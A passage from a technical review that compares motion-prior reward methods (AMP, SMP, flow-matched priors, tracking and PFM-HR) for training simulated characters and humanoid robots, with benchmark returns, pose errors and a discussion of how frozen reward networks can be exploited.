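| Task | AMP, Mu and colleagues | SMP, Mu and colleagues | AMP, Mo and colleagues | SMP, Mo and colleagues |
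|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.634 | 0.914 | 299 | 496 |
| Reaching a location | 0.737 | 0.793 | 408 | 376 |
| Dodging a ball | 0.233 | 0.733 | 424 | 447 |

Both papers report a large advantage for SMP in steering. Mo and colleagues also found that it did better at following a path (252 against 184) and dribbling a ball (458 against 319).

The dodgeball results differ between the two papers. Mu and colleagues suggest that AMP became unstable because dodging differs so much from the running in their clips. Yet AMP nearly matched SMP in Mo and colleagues' experiments, where the reference data was also locomotion. For dodgeball, Mu and colleagues gave SMP twice as much weight on style as on the task but gave AMP equal weights, so tuning may explain part of the gap. Mo and colleagues didn't measure motion quality directly, so we can't tell from their returns which policies moved more naturally.

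### A prior refitted after every rollout

In *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, Zou and colleagues train the reward network alongside the policy rather than freezing it. After each rollout, they hold the policy fixed and update the reward network 128 times. AMP scores a rollout before training the discriminator on it, whereas Zou and colleagues train their network on the new rollout first, so it can correct a falsely high score before the policy receives the reward.

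Their method avoids a classifier by pairing windows of the policy's motion with windows from the clips, much as the Wasserstein distance does. A policy trained on the simplest reward based on these pairs, which uses the average of the matching reference frames as its target, stood still. The matching frames come from different phases of the gait, so forward leg swings in some frames cancel backward swings in others, and averaging removed 87–90% of the leg velocity.

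Zou and colleagues instead train a network to approximate a score computed from the pairing. They also train its gradient at points along the straight lines from the policy's motion to the matching clips, where a discriminator's loss imposes no constraint. In a test, they fitted the network to the motion of a standing robot and used it to score the motion of a walking one. Its scores correlated at 0.898 with the directly computed scores, compared with 0.463 without the training along the lines.

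The extra training also raised the walking speed from 0.147 m/s to 0.338 m/s when every episode started from the default pose. When episodes started from clip poses, the full method reached 0.727 m/s and AMP 0.478 m/s, but a simpler version trained only on score values was faster than both, at 0.776 m/s. These differences may not be repeatable because the experiments used only one training seed.

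### Tracking as a fixed reward

A hand-written tracking reward is also fixed, and it has no network whose errors the policy could exploit. In tests by Mu and colleagues, the walking error was 0.010 m for tracking, 0.028 m for AMP and 0.030 m for SMP. The running error was 0.013 m for tracking, 0.088 m for AMP and 0.067 m for SMP. Tracking did worse than the learned priors on the spin kick and cartwheel, but it was run without its usual early termination.

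*LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026), an open-source benchmark, offers tracking and GAIL on the same robots, with motions retargeted to each body and the same motion metrics for both methods. Its imitation setups can also end an episode when the robot strays too far from the reference pose, so a comparison of rewards has to account for that rule.

Tracking needs a suitable target pose at every moment, and for some tasks there isn't one available. No clip shows in advance how to dodge a ball thrown from a random direction, and a robot steering through a crowd may have to change its gait halfway through a stride. A motion planner could generate targets, but they would have to suit the task and be physically possible for the robot to follow.

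### When a frozen score is wrong

AMP's discriminator can lower its score for a movement that the policy overuses, such as standing still. A frozen score depends only on the clips, so the reward for standing stays the same however often the policy does it. Standing may even score higher than walking, because standing frames are nearly identical and form a dense cluster in the data.

Mu and colleagues report that SMP policies can collapse onto a small subset of skills, especially with large datasets. AMP has the same weakness in practice, so retraining the discriminator counters collapse but doesn't reliably prevent it.

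A frozen network also can't correct a false high score, so if a limp scores well, it will keep scoring well for the whole run. The best evidence of this danger is still the frozen AMP discriminator that policies exploited in the walking-style tests. The frozen discriminator also failed when the goal was to run at a commanded speed, with a return of 0.158, compared with 0.904 when the discriminator kept training.

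Freezing alone doesn't explain the failure, because SMP's network was also frozen and its policies did well on the same tests. The difference in how the two networks were trained is probably the cause. By the end of AMP training, the discriminator trains mostly on fairly good motion from recent policies, so it hasn't trained for a long time on the kinds of failures a new policy starts with. SMP's network trains on clips with noise added in every direction, so it covers more of the motion around the reference.

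Random noise still doesn't cover every fault. A limp is a smooth, coordinated error across many frames, and independent noise almost never produces one. The network therefore has to extrapolate when it scores a limp, and the score may be wrong.

There is little direct evidence of policies exploiting SMP or NEAR in this way. SMP's low pose errors and high style accuracy are evidence against widespread exploitation, because neither measure comes from the reward. One exception was the "Skip" style, where SMP's accuracy was 0.646 ± 0.350, compared with 0.985 for AMP. SMP's task return was slightly higher, however. The policy may have exploited the reward, or it may have adopted an easier gait despite a lower style reward. NEAR's results are weaker evidence, because selecting the 20 best-rewarded trajectories can hide failures.

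One way to limit the damage is to let a frozen score reduce another reward but never add to it. *PFM-HR* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a frozen flow-matching model of individual poses, which is unrelated to the method of Zou and colleagues. The model measures whether the joints are changing together in a familiar way. If a movement scores below the 5th percentile of the reference clip's own scores, the tracking reward shrinks by up to 39%. A falsely high score therefore leaves the tracking reward the same as it would be without the model.

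Gao and colleagues added this check to an existing tracking system for humanoid robots. Policies needed 15–31% fewer training samples to reach an 80% success rate across a spin kick, a kick combination, a cartwheel and a backflip. The method needs a motion clip to track, so it can't replace AMP where no suitable target motion exists.
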